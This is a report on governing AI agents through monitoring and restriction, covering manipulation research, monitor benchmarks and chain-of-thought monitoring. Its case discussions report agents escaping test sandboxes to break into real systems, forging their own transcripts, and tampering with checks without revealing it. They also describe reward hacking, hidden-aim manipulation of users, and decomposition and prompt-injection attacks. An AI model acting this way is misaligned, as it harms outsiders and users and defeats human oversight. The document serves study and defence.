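# Monitoring and restriction as strategies for governing harmful AI agent behaviour

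## Harmful agent behaviour and two ways of governing it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by choosing actions, such as sending messages, running code or using websites. Companies already use agents to write software, answer customers and help people shop. An agent can harm the person who uses it, such as by deceiving or steering them, and it can harm people who have nothing to do with its task, such as by breaking into their computers. The two main strategies against such harm are monitoring and restriction. Monitoring means observing an agent's behaviour and responding to what is found. Restriction means limiting in advance how an agent is built, what it can access or what objective it has, so that some harms cannot occur whether or not anyone is watching.

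### The parts of an agent

There is no consensus on what counts as an agent, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) offers a definition that covers most current products. It describes an agent as a system that receives a task in ordinary language and carries out a sequence of actions, with a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) deciding along the way which actions to take, in what order and how many. An agent may take a different path each time it is given the same task, so nobody can predict its behaviour from its design.

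A shopping assistant on a bookseller's website uses a language model to read what the customer types and choose the next step. Its instructions are standing text from the bookseller that describes its role and that the customer normally doesn't see. Its tools let it search the catalogue, fill a basket and perhaps charge a card. Its memory holds the conversation so far and sometimes details from earlier visits. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which presents a risk framework for agents, includes only these four components: model, instructions, tools and memory. Governance also needs to consider two more, the agent's permissions and its objective.

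Permissions determine what an agent may do with each tool. An assistant with permission to read the order database can look up a late parcel, but it needs permission to write to the database before it can cancel the order. IMDA calls the range of actions open to an agent its action-space, and distinguishes this from autonomy, the degree to which the agent decides for itself how to proceed. A coding agent that may read any file on its own initiative but may not change any has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space. An agent that operates a computer and browser has a large action-space, because it can do nearly anything a person at the keyboard could.

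The objective is what the agent's choices aim at. It is harder to identify than the other parts because it comes from several sources, which can conflict. The customer asks for a good crime novel, the bookseller's instructions favour certain publishers, and training adds tendencies of its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company, which develops the Claude models, deliberately trained a model on tasks where cheating could earn high marks. The model became willing to take potentially harmful actions for the sake of a score.

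An earlier definition, in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), describes assistants whose function is to plan and carry out actions for a user "in line with the user's expectations". It doesn't address most harmful cases, in which the assistant fails to work as its user hopes.

### Who wants the harm

The shopping assistant becomes harmful when the bookseller tells it to steer customers towards sponsored books and customers mistake its sales talk for impartial advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found that 61.2% of participants picked a sponsored book when using an assistant of this kind, compared with 22.4% when using a search page that ranked those books near the top.

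A research agent with internet access can do a different kind of harm. Suppose someone asks it to gather figures from public websites. One site refuses the request, and the agent, still trying to finish the task, finds a weakness in the site and breaks in. The victim is an organisation that never agreed to deal with the agent. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, describes a real case much like this.

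In the bookshop example, the deployer wants the harm, and the assistant is following its instructions. The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent into service, and may be separate from the developer who trained the model and the user who talks to it. In the other example, the research agent breaks in without being asked. But if a user had told it to attack the same site, the record of its actions might look much the same, so telling the two cases apart requires knowing what was requested as well as what the agent did.

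Unasked harm has several causes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about the company's coding agent, lists four:

- The agent is overeager. It understands the goal and goes further than the user would approve. One agent, whose user had asked it to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project), tried to delete branches on the remote server, when the user may have meant only local ones.
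- The agent makes an honest mistake about how far an action reaches, for example by taking a shared resource for a test copy.
- An outsider hijacks the agent by planting instructions in a file or web page that it reads. Engineers call this prompt injection.
- The model is misaligned, which in the standard case means that it pursues a goal of its own.

Prompt injection fits the division by source least well, because someone does want the harm, but that person is on neither the deployer's nor the user's side. The line between overeagerness and misalignment is also blurred. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed several real break-ins by its models and judged the conduct misaligned, even though the models were trying to solve their exercises throughout.

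The International AI Safety Report, as summarised by IISD, instead sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. Asking who wants the harm has one practical advantage over this division, which is that it indicates who has a reason to run the safeguards. A bookseller that profits from steering has little reason to act on an alarm about it, so effective monitoring of the shopping assistant probably has to come from outside the company. The deployer of the research agent, however, normally wants the break-in stopped as much as anyone does.

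### A test for telling monitoring from restriction

Most safeguards are either monitoring or restriction. Monitoring depends on detecting something about the agent's behaviour and responding to it, while restriction sets limits that hold regardless of what anyone detects.

For the research agent, an example of monitoring is a program that reads each command and raises an alarm at anything resembling an attack. An example of restriction is cutting the machine off from the internet, which blocks attacks on websites and harmless uses such as checking the weather alike. For the shopping assistant, monitoring could mean having a reviewer read conversations and look for pressure on the customer. Restriction could mean withholding the list of sponsored books from the model, which cannot deliberately favour sponsored books if it cannot identify them.

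Monitoring fails when the monitor misses harmful behaviour, raises the alarm too late, or alerts someone who does nothing. A restriction fails when it has a gap or covers the wrong thing. Restrictions also make an agent less useful even when nothing goes wrong, because they block harmless uses along with harmful ones. For example, a research agent without internet access can do little research.

Some safeguards are harder to sort into monitoring or restriction. After its models had broken into real systems during tests, Anthropic built a classifier (a model that assigns a text or action to a category such as harmful or harmless) to detect attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This is monitoring, even though it blocks actions, because it stops only the attempts it recognises. Anthropic's default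 for cybersecurity tests, a sealed environment with no internet access, is restriction because it doesn't depend on recognising an attempt.

An absolute rule can also depend on detection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes "hard denies", categories of action that the classifier should never approve, such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. These rules have no exceptions, but the classifier still has to detect that a particular command falls under one, so the restriction is enforced through monitoring.

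A spending cap counts as restriction because it doesn't rely on judging whether a purchase is suspicious. Something has to add up the payments, which is detection of a sort, but the total is just a number. One of IMDA's case studies concerns Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company with a payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director declares a ceiling for the bank transfer, and secure hardware checks every action against the declared limits and blocks any that fall outside them. The agent can still misspend money below the ceiling. An alert for unusual-looking payments, which would be monitoring, might catch some of that.

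Mandatory human approval combines restriction and monitoring. If every payment has to wait until a person agrees to it, the wait is a restriction because it happens every time. The person's decision is a form of monitoring, and it is only as reliable as their attention. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, but most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone proves little. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the company's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers had no project of their own at stake, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product, but the gap is too large for those factors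 alone to explain. Approval also needs a rule for when the approver is unreachable. IMDA recommends refusing the action by default. Letting it go ahead would remove the restriction as well as the monitoring.

A logging requirement by itself is neither monitoring nor restriction. It applies at all times, as a restriction does, but prevents nothing, and it becomes part of monitoring only when somebody reads the log and can act on it. Anthropic says that before the incidents of summer 2026 it generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact. Such a review can explain a break-in but comes too late to stop it.

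An instruction such as "Do not access the internet" counts as a restriction because it applies whether or not anyone detects harm. It is weaker than other limits because it works only if the model obeys it. IMDA therefore advises companies to block a tool where they can, and to add monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable.

### Transparency as a third option

Transparency means making a system's nature, purpose or behaviour known to other people. It leaves the response to whoever receives the information and doesn't itself stop the agent. Disclosure is transparency towards the people an AI system deals with, for example through a "Sponsored" label beside a book or a notice telling customers that they are talking to a machine.

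The effect of transparency depends largely on who receives the information. IMDA wants users to know at least what actions an agent can take, what data it can reach and what their own responsibilities are. A customer who learns that the bookshop's assistant promotes certain titles can give its advice less weight or shop elsewhere. Companies that buy agents from a vendor can insist on certain features or narrow the agent's use. Auditors and researchers need more than a label because, as Salvi and colleagues note, it is difficult to audit a conversational system without access to its objectives, constraints and logs. A regulator with the same material could order changes, and transparency would then be an input to monitoring.

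Bystanders are the hardest group to help. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported by Scientific American, an agent targeted a real software maintainer who was not part of the test. Notifying the agent's user would not have helped the maintainer.

### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

Two rates describe how well a monitor works. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Both are needed to judge a monitor, since one that flags everything has a perfect detection rate but is useless. The false-alarm rate can easily be mistaken for the share of alarms that are false, but that share also depends on how common harm is.

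A monitor's designer can usually trade false alarms for misses, or the reverse, as Anthropic's figures for its coding agent illustrate. The agent's classifier has two stages: a fast filter that checks each action and errs towards blocking, and a slower stage that reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. On 10,000 real actions by the company's own staff, the filter alone had a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, or about 850 needless blocks. Adding the second stage cut the rate to 0.4%, or about 40 blocks, but increased the misses. On a set of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, the filter alone missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%. The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Here a false alarm does little harm, because the agent tries another route.

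A detection rate depends on the cases used to measure it. The full system missed 5.7% of a thousand artificial attempts to smuggle data out. An independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used tasks that left the permitted scope or the risk deliberately unclear. It found a miss rate significantly above 17%, in part because the classifier does not review some file edits. The sample of 52 cases is also small.

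To calculate either rate, evaluators must first sort the test cases into harmful and harmless. This is often manageable for the research agent, because a website's owner can say whether the agent had permission to enter. It is harder for the shopping assistant, because booksellers have long recommended books enthusiastically, sometimes for pay. Evaluators must decide what separates this kind of promotion from manipulation before they can count the cases a monitor misses.

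## What manipulation is and whether it can be recognised

Philosophers have not settled what separates manipulation from acceptable influence, even between people. They usually start by contrasting manipulation with rational persuasion. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) defines rational persuasion as influence that works through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It defines manipulation as influence that exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making.

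Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief, and most researchers treat it as one kind of manipulation. But manipulation can also work through true statements. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of someone who tries to keep you off a plane by telling you about real recent crashes. Coercion differs from manipulation because it leaves a person's judgement intact and removes their options until only one acceptable choice remains. An assistant that locked customers out of their e-books until they bought a subscription would be coercing them, and they would understand what was happening.

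Real conversations mix persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. They concede that persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice.

### Four axes

Carroll and colleagues reviewed earlier definitions of manipulation and found that they depend on the concepts of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Some of these can be present without the others. For example, the bookshop's assistant might be trained to maximise sales and pick up a habit of mentioning when stock is low. It might truthfully tell a customer that only three copies of a novel are left, and the customer might then buy the novel at the normal price and enjoy it.

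- An incentive exists if influencing the user raises the reward that the system receives in training. It does here, because the warning increases sales.
- Intent, as Carroll and colleagues use the word, means that the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. The assistant has no intent if it is only repeating a phrase that happened to work.
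- Covertness is the degree to which the user is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. The customer takes the warning for a courtesy, so the influence is covert.
- Harm means, roughly, that the person ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been. This customer doesn't.

The assistant's sentence would count as manipulation under a definition that requires only an incentive and covertness, but not under one that requires all four.

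Incentives are probably the easiest of the four to analyse. Researchers draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from the system's actions to the things they affect and on to its reward. If a path from action to reward passes through the user's state of mind, the system has an incentive to change that state. A recommender system rewarded for clicks over many days has this incentive, because the posts it shows today affect what the user will click on tomorrow. But a system may never act on such an incentive. A language model can also learn manipulative behaviour by imitating novels and web pages, without being rewarded for influencing anyone.

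Intent is harder to establish, since most proposed tests require access to the system's internal model of the world. But if the definition leaves intent out, one-off accidents would count as manipulation. Harm has to be measured against a baseline, because people's opinions drift even without AI, and a news app that changes beliefs by informing its readers does not harm them. Somebody has to decide which changes would have happened anyway and which were bad, and Carroll and colleagues expect that decision to be politically fraught.

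### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

The sharpest dispute is over whether manipulation must be covert. The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation in 2019 as "intentionally and covertly influencing" someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Carroll and colleagues lean the same way. They regard influence that a person knows about as persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if not.

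Michael Klenk, a philosopher at TU Delft, argued in 2022 that manipulation is "sometimes hidden, always careless". According to the Rathenau Instituut article *Five conclusions about AI and manipulation*, which draws on expert interviews, his position is that manipulators act without concern for the other person, who may or may not notice the manipulation.

Guilt trips support Klenk's view that manipulation need not be hidden. A man whose mother sighs that she will just spend Christmas alone usually knows what she is doing, but he may go home anyway. This isn't coercion, because staying away is still an acceptable option, and it is hardly rational persuasion either, so it doesn't fit the division that Carroll and colleagues propose. In the Rathenau series, Dries Cuijpers of the Dutch consumer regulator ACM similarly notes that some techniques work even on people who understand them.

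The two views lead to different conclusions about disclosure. Suppose the assistant announces that a publisher is paying for its recommendation and that it mentions low stock because this makes people buy faster. By Susser and colleagues' definition, this is no longer manipulation, because nothing is hidden. For Klenk, it may still be manipulation, because the assistant chooses its words by what sells, without regard to the customer's interests. A later section covers experiments on how much disclosure weakens the influence in practice.

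Even on the first view, ordinary labels fall well short of full disclosure. A "Sponsored" tag reveals the motive but not the method. Users may also not know how a system makes its decisions, how its developer trained it, or that a system is operating at all. Carroll and colleagues find it unclear which of these gaps make influence covert.

### Harmful process and harmful outcome

Another disagreement is about where the harm lies. El-Sayed and colleagues separate outcome harm, which comes from what the person ends up believing or doing, from process harm, which comes from the way the influence worked. An AI system might use good arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and that person might then develop an eating disorder. The outcome would be harmful even though the process was not. If the system used invented statistics to frighten a smoker into quitting, the outcome would be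 good but the process would be harmful, because it bypassed the smoker's judgement. Many philosophers regard such a process as wrong in itself, though other considerations can outweigh the wrong.

Process is more practical to monitor in conversations than outcomes, because the same text can help one user and harm another. Advice to count calories, for example, can endanger a user who is already underweight. El-Sayed and colleagues recommend working on process harms partly because they are more tractable and there is less dispute about whether they are harmful. Regulators and companies, however, have often started from outcomes. The EU AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Google DeepMind's (2026) safety threshold for manipulation similarly covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour "in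 ways which could lead to severe harm".

### What a classifier would need to know

A classifier on the bookseller's website reads the conversation, which doesn't contain most of what these definitions require. Incentives depend on how the developer trained the model, and intent depends on what happens inside it. Covertness depends on what the customer understands, and asking customers may not settle this, because the question itself can prompt them to answer yes. Harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. Klenk's carelessness, if it applies to software at all, depends on the assistant's objective.

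The definition from El-Sayed and colleagues suits a classifier best because it applies to a model's outputs and requires neither intent nor covertness. The same paper proposes using language models to classify manipulative text. But the text alone is sometimes not enough. For example, a classifier without access to the stock records cannot tell whether "Only three copies left" is useful information or false urgency.

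*DarkBench* (2025), a set of test prompts for chatbots, gets around some of this by making the question narrower. It covers dark patterns, a term from web design for features that trick or pressure users. Each category has its own type of prompt, written so that the pattern will be easy to spot in the reply:

- For user retention, a lonely user asks the chatbot to be a friend.
- For brand bias, the user asks which chatbot is the best, which gives the model a chance to favour its own maker.
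- For sycophancy, the user puts forward a conspiracy theory or a pseudoscientific belief, such as a flat Earth, and the label depends on whether the model goes along with it.
- For sneaking, the user asks for grammar corrections to a statement of opinion. The thing to look for is a change in the opinion itself.

A labeller can judge the reply to a sneaking prompt by comparing two short texts, without a theory of autonomy, but somebody has to stage the situation first. In a real bookshop, customers' messages don't indicate which trick to look for, and steering can build up over many exchanges. Another category, harmful generation, includes a request for an essay in which a made-up doctor recommends starvation diets. Writing the essay is harmful, but it hardly manipulates the user who asked for it.

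### How far people agree on the label

Developers check classifiers against human judgements. If people disagree about which conversations are manipulative, a classifier's measured accuracy depends on whose labels the developer chose.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask an AI assistant for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and came in six versions. Two had a harmful hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on AI or getting them to spend more, two had a hidden aim meant to benefit people, and two had no hidden aim. In each pair, one version also used a personal profile of the participant. Participants rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of five to ten exchanges. One such statement was that investing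 more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

When the assistant had a harmful aim, the odds of a participant moving towards the harmful belief roughly doubled. This is a better indication of the effect of manipulation than the average change in ratings of 15.8 points, which counts movement in either direction and includes people whose assistant had no hidden aim. The researchers measured beliefs only straight after the conversation, so the change may not have lasted.

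Two trained raters then scored 17 of the conversations for manipulation on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave the same score to six of them (35.3%). Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.61.

Alpha corrects for agreement that would arise by luck:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. Suppose two raters each call 90% of conversations harmless. If they assigned those labels at random, they would still agree on 82% of conversations and disagree on 18%. If they actually disagree on 9%, half the chance rate, alpha is only 0.5, even though they agree on 91%. On a scale with ordered steps, alpha also treats a one-point gap as less serious than a four-point gap. The two raters who reached 0.61 rarely gave the same score, so they must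 have broadly agreed on which conversations were worse. Researchers commonly want an alpha of at least 0.8 and consider anything below about 0.67 too weak even for tentative conclusions.

Shen and colleagues also gave the raters' instructions to a language model. Its scores had a correlation of 0.57 with the human ones, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The sample was small, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

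The raters agreed much more when they scored how strongly the assistant had pursued a hidden aim. They gave identical scores to 76.5% of the conversations, and alpha rose to 0.80. Human scores averaged 4.54 out of 5 for the versions with a hidden aim and 1.42 for those without. The AI judge's averages were 2.17 and 1.17, so it ranked the two groups correctly but scored the hidden-aim versions much lower than people did.

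### Measuring manipulative cues and their effects

Google DeepMind tests its models for process and outcome separately. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments on the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, covering public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

About a third of the participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and was instructed to use specific manipulative techniques. Another third talked to a model that had the same kind of goal but was not instructed to use those techniques and was told not to deceive or invent facts. The rest read one-sided information cards. A language model then searched the public policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency.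 The researchers measured outcomes by asking participants for their views before and after, and by offering them choices that seemed real, such as signing a petition.

| Public policy experiments | Hidden goal and manipulative instructions | Hidden goal only | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model replies containing a cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | not applicable |
| Participants whose existing view grew much stronger | 56% | 55% | 47% |
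| Participants who agreed to sign the petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |

The instructions more than tripled the rate of manipulative cues but made almost no difference to what people believed or did. Finance was a partial exception, where views strengthened in 49% of participants with the instructions, 42% without them and 17% with the cards. In the health experiments, the model with only a hidden goal strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did. Appeals to fear or guilt may even make a model less persuasive, as conversations containing them tended to change fewer minds. Conversations that disparaged other groups tended to change more. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct these correlations for the number of comparisons they made.

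The cue counts also depend on the AI judge that produced them. On examples that outside experts had labelled as clear cases, the judge was right 94.8% of the time. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it matched the labels of ordinary human raters only 57.3% of the time. The harder set had no reliable labels to compare the judge against, so the lower figure does not only reflect the judge's errors. When experts labelled a small sample of these cases, their agreement with the judge had an alpha of 0.15, and their agreement with the ordinary raters had an alpha of −0.046, slightly worse than chance.

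Google DeepMind has kept testing newer models. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes an assessment of harmful manipulation, with independent external testing. The report classes manipulation as misuse, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. That category better fits cases where a deployer wants to steer people than the cases that most concern Carroll and colleagues, in which a system learns to manipulate without anyone intending it.

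### Whether a rough proxy is enough

An engineer might reply that this philosophy matters little, because a manipulation classifier needs only a proxy, something measurable that accompanies manipulation often enough to be useful. Spam filters work well although nobody has an exact definition of spam. The 94.8% figure supports this argument. Lying about stock levels to close a sale counts as manipulation under nearly every definition, and a classifier that caught only cases like that would still be worth having.

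FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, uses a proxy that does not require a definition of manipulation. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026) reports how often models try to persuade people on such topics, whether or not their methods are manipulative. In August 2025, even the most cautious model tested tried in about a quarter of clearly harmful cases. Two later models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, almost never did. The proxy works because any persuasion on those topics is unwelcome. A bookseller's assistant is supposed to persuade, so counting its attempts would not reveal whether it manipulates customers.

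The evidence for proxies is weaker for ordinary commercial steering. Shen and colleagues ran four existing detection methods on all their conversations and compared the scores with how far each person's belief had moved. Eight of the nine scores had correlations close to zero, and the highest correlation, for a general rating of persuasiveness, was only 0.137. But even a perfect detector of manipulation might correlate poorly with belief change, because good arguments change beliefs too, and a failed attempt at manipulation is still a harmful process. The result does rule out using these scores to estimate how much influence an assistant has had.

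A more serious problem is that a bookseller can steer customers without telling its assistant to use guilt or fear. It can give the assistant a sales goal instead. In DeepMind's policy experiments, a hidden goal alone worked about as well as explicit instructions to manipulate, and it produced far fewer manipulative cues. If cues occurred independently, a conversation with five model replies would contain at least one cue about 84% of the time under manipulative instructions, but only about 37% of the time with the hidden goal alone. A monitor that looked for cues would therefore miss most of the hidden-goal conversations, even if it recognised every cue correctly.

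The most promising proxy in these studies is whether the assistant is pursuing an aim that the user doesn't know about. The two raters agreed best on this question, which comes close to what Susser and colleagues mean by manipulation and doesn't depend on spotting particular phrases. But the raters judged conversations from an experiment in which the researchers had written the hidden aims themselves. An outside monitor of the bookshop would first need to see the assistant's instructions, which the bookseller controls.

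## How agents are monitored, and the case for relying on it

A monitor can judge only what it sees, and its judgement helps only if someone acts on it in time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a simulated attack that shows how much has to go right for monitoring to work. A user gives an agent a series of small jobs, each meant to look innocent by itself. At message 14 of the conversation, the agent drafts an email that tricks people into revealing their passwords. At message 25, it commits to sending the email. The agent then receives the passwords, logs in with them, and at message 68 emails the stolen data to the attacker.

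### From record to response

A full record for monitoring this agent would contain the user's messages, the agent's replies, every tool call with its result, and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. The agent must not be able to edit this record. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sealed environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had researched how to alter or delete their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful forgeries, all of them small.

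The designer then decides which part of the record the monitor sees and how often it checks, which Pramod and colleagues call the view and the cadence. At message 25, a monitor that sees only the latest message might find little more than a decision to send an email, while one that sees the whole conversation also has the text of the email and the requests that led to it.

In most of the benchmark's tests, a language model acting as the monitor then writes a few sentences of reasoning and rates how suspicious the agent's conduct is, from 1 to 10. The model can rate the same conduct differently each time, so the researchers usually average five ratings.

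The monitor flags a conversation when its score reaches a threshold. Pramod and colleagues let each monitor flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, which would be far too many for a large service. Suppose a service handles a million conversations and one in 10,000 is harmful. At that limit, a monitor with a 95% detection rate would flag 95 of the 100 harmful conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones. Reviewers would read roughly a thousand false alarms for every real case. A service of that size needs a much higher threshold, or a second check before flagged conversations reach a reviewer.

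The last step is the response. Blocking the action at message 25 keeps the email from going out. Pausing the agent gives a reviewer time to read through the conversation, although an innocent user would have to wait. Investigators can search other conversations for the same pattern, and the developer can use the results to retrain the model or correct the monitor. By message 71, blocking and pausing no longer help, because nobody can recall the stolen data.

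### Four places to look

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute, divides what an overseer can examine into four "surfaces": internal activations, chain of thought, external actions and communication between agents.

Internal activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Engineers can train a probe, a small classifier that detects a particular pattern in them. The model produces these numbers anyway, so a probe needs little extra computation and can run while the agent works. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. But a probe needs examples to learn from. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) compared probes with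 the simpler method of describing the monitoring task to a language model and asking for a verdict. The simpler method was a reasonable option when the amount of computation didn't matter, but probes could do substantially better with enough training data.

A probe also gives a score without an explanation, so reviewers must look elsewhere to find out what the agent was doing. Only whoever runs the model can read its activations, which usually excludes a bookseller who rents one over the internet. Even developers don't always use activations. Henry notes that neither METR's 91-page report on the Hugging Face break-in nor OpenAI's 51-page report mentions them.

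The chain of thought is easier to interpret because it is in ordinary language. Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, brought together researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations to recommend that developers monitor it for signs of an intent to misbehave. They also warned that the opportunity might be fragile. OpenAI's researchers then measured how useful it was. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a given property of an agent's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. Their score for it is:

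monitorability = detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, one that flips a coin scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 1. Across the tests, a monitor that read only the chain of thought clearly beat one that read only the agent's actions and final answers. A monitor that read everything generally did best, and longer chains of thought were usually more informative.

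One test gave a model an impossible programming task, so it could pass the checks only by tampering with them. In one run, the model wrote in its reasoning that a trick involving the program's clock was "arguably cheating". In another, the model tampered with the checks and its reasoning contained no sign of it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a brief from an industry body, explains where such gaps are likely. Current models can't reason at length without writing the steps down, so monitoring their reasoning works best for harms that need complex planning. A model can take a simple harmful action without first writing anything revealing. The Forum also advises developers not to train chains of thought to "look nice", because a model might learn to write acceptable reasoning while still acting badly. This limits how developers can respond to a flag, since punishing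 the model for the flagged reasoning could make later misbehaviour harder to catch. The next section covers evidence that the chain of thought is already becoming less informative.

An agent harms outsiders through external actions such as commands, payments and messages to people, and a monitor can observe these whether or not the model writes down its reasoning. People outside the developer can see some of them too. A website's owner, for example, can see the requests that reach the site. But the same command can serve very different purposes, and an agent can prepare a harmful step through many ordinary ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that experts disagree about whether monitoring actions, with ways to block or reverse them, will be enough to prevent harm. In the case of the bookshop's assistant, the action is the sales talk,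 and a monitor often can't tell from the wording whether the assistant has a hidden aim.

When several agents share a task, their messages to each other matter because they might reveal a plan even when each agent's own record looks harmless. The agents in the Hugging Face case used an unauthorised message board, which left behind about 1.2 million file fragments, according to Hall and Thompson (2026) in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*. A monitor has to find a channel before reading it, and then has to handle the volume. If the agents belong to different companies, perhaps no single monitor has access to all their records.

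### What a monitor should see and remember

Pramod and colleagues built their benchmark to compare monitors on two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, like the password theft, the user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. The other kind is prompt injection, where the harmful instruction comes from an outsider. The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations on the benchmark's roughly 6,200 simulated conversations.

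They also measured timing. Each harmful conversation has a "harm window", which starts when the agent first commits to anything harmful and ends when it carries out the overall goal. In the password theft, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. The table shows results for four designs, all with Google's Gemma 4 model as the monitor and a false-alarm rate of at most 10%.

| What the monitor sees and judges | Decomposition: detected | Decomposition: first flag in window | Injection: detected | Injection: first flag in window |
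|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message only; judges the agent's action | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Whole conversation; judges the intent behind the tasks | 96% | 17% | no workable threshold | no workable threshold |
| Whole conversation; judges the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotes that a model extracts from the conversation; scores the quotes | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

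Among the monitors that judged the agent's action, the one given the whole conversation caught more of both attacks than the one given only the latest message. But Pramod and colleagues based the extraction design on earlier work by Arike and colleagues, who found that monitors often do better when given less text. Pramod and colleagues also cite Hills and colleagues, who tested an agent that spread a hidden task over several separate code changes. Giving monitors more history did not defeat this tactic, but a monitor that kept a running record of suspicious signs did.

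The choice of what the monitor judges mattered even more for injections. The monitor that judged the intent behind the tasks had a false-alarm rate of at least 63%, partly because the test's harmless cases are conversations in which the agent receives a planted instruction and ignores it. The malicious text therefore appears in both harmful and harmless cases. A company might well want to know about a planted instruction that its agent ignored, but it would not want to shut the agent down for ignoring it. To decide when to shut an agent down, a monitor has to judge what the agent does.

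The weak timing results for decomposition come almost entirely from flags that arrive before the window opens. Many of these flags concern preparatory steps that cause no direct harm, and in one of 21 cases inspected, the conversation contained nothing harmful yet. The researchers count early flags as failures because someone who receives one may have nothing to act on, or may act wrongly. This seems harsh, since stopping the password theft at message 20 would also have prevented it, but a reviewer who opened the conversation at that point could reasonably dismiss the alarm.

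Some monitors also wrongly flagged conversations in which the agent refused to do harm. The researchers took harmful conversations and replaced the agent's first harmful step with a refusal. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations.

The results probably overstate how well the monitors work. A single Gemma model wrote all the agents' messages and tool results, and nobody in the simulated conversations was trying to evade the monitor. The researchers also chose the thresholds for the timing scores using the same conversations they reported results on. When they fixed the thresholds in advance, Gemma's timing scores for decomposition fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

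### Screening cheaply first

A capable monitor is expensive to run on every action. Developers therefore use cascades, in which a cheap classifier screens everything and a costlier one examines only what the cheap one flags. If the system raises an alarm only when both stages agree, then:

- detection rate = d₁ × d₂
- false-alarm rate = f₁ × f₂
- cost per action = c₁ + s × c₂

Here d and f are each stage's detection and false-alarm rates, and the second stage's rates are measured only on the cases that reach it. The costs are c₁ and c₂, and s is the share of actions that the first stage flags.

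The classifier for Anthropic's coding agent, described earlier, works this way. Its second stage cleared about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but also about 11% of the harmful actions the first stage had caught. If the first stage uses one unit of compute per action and flags 8.5% of actions, and the second stage uses 100 units per flagged action, the two stages together average about 9.5 units per action, compared with 100 for running the second stage on every action.

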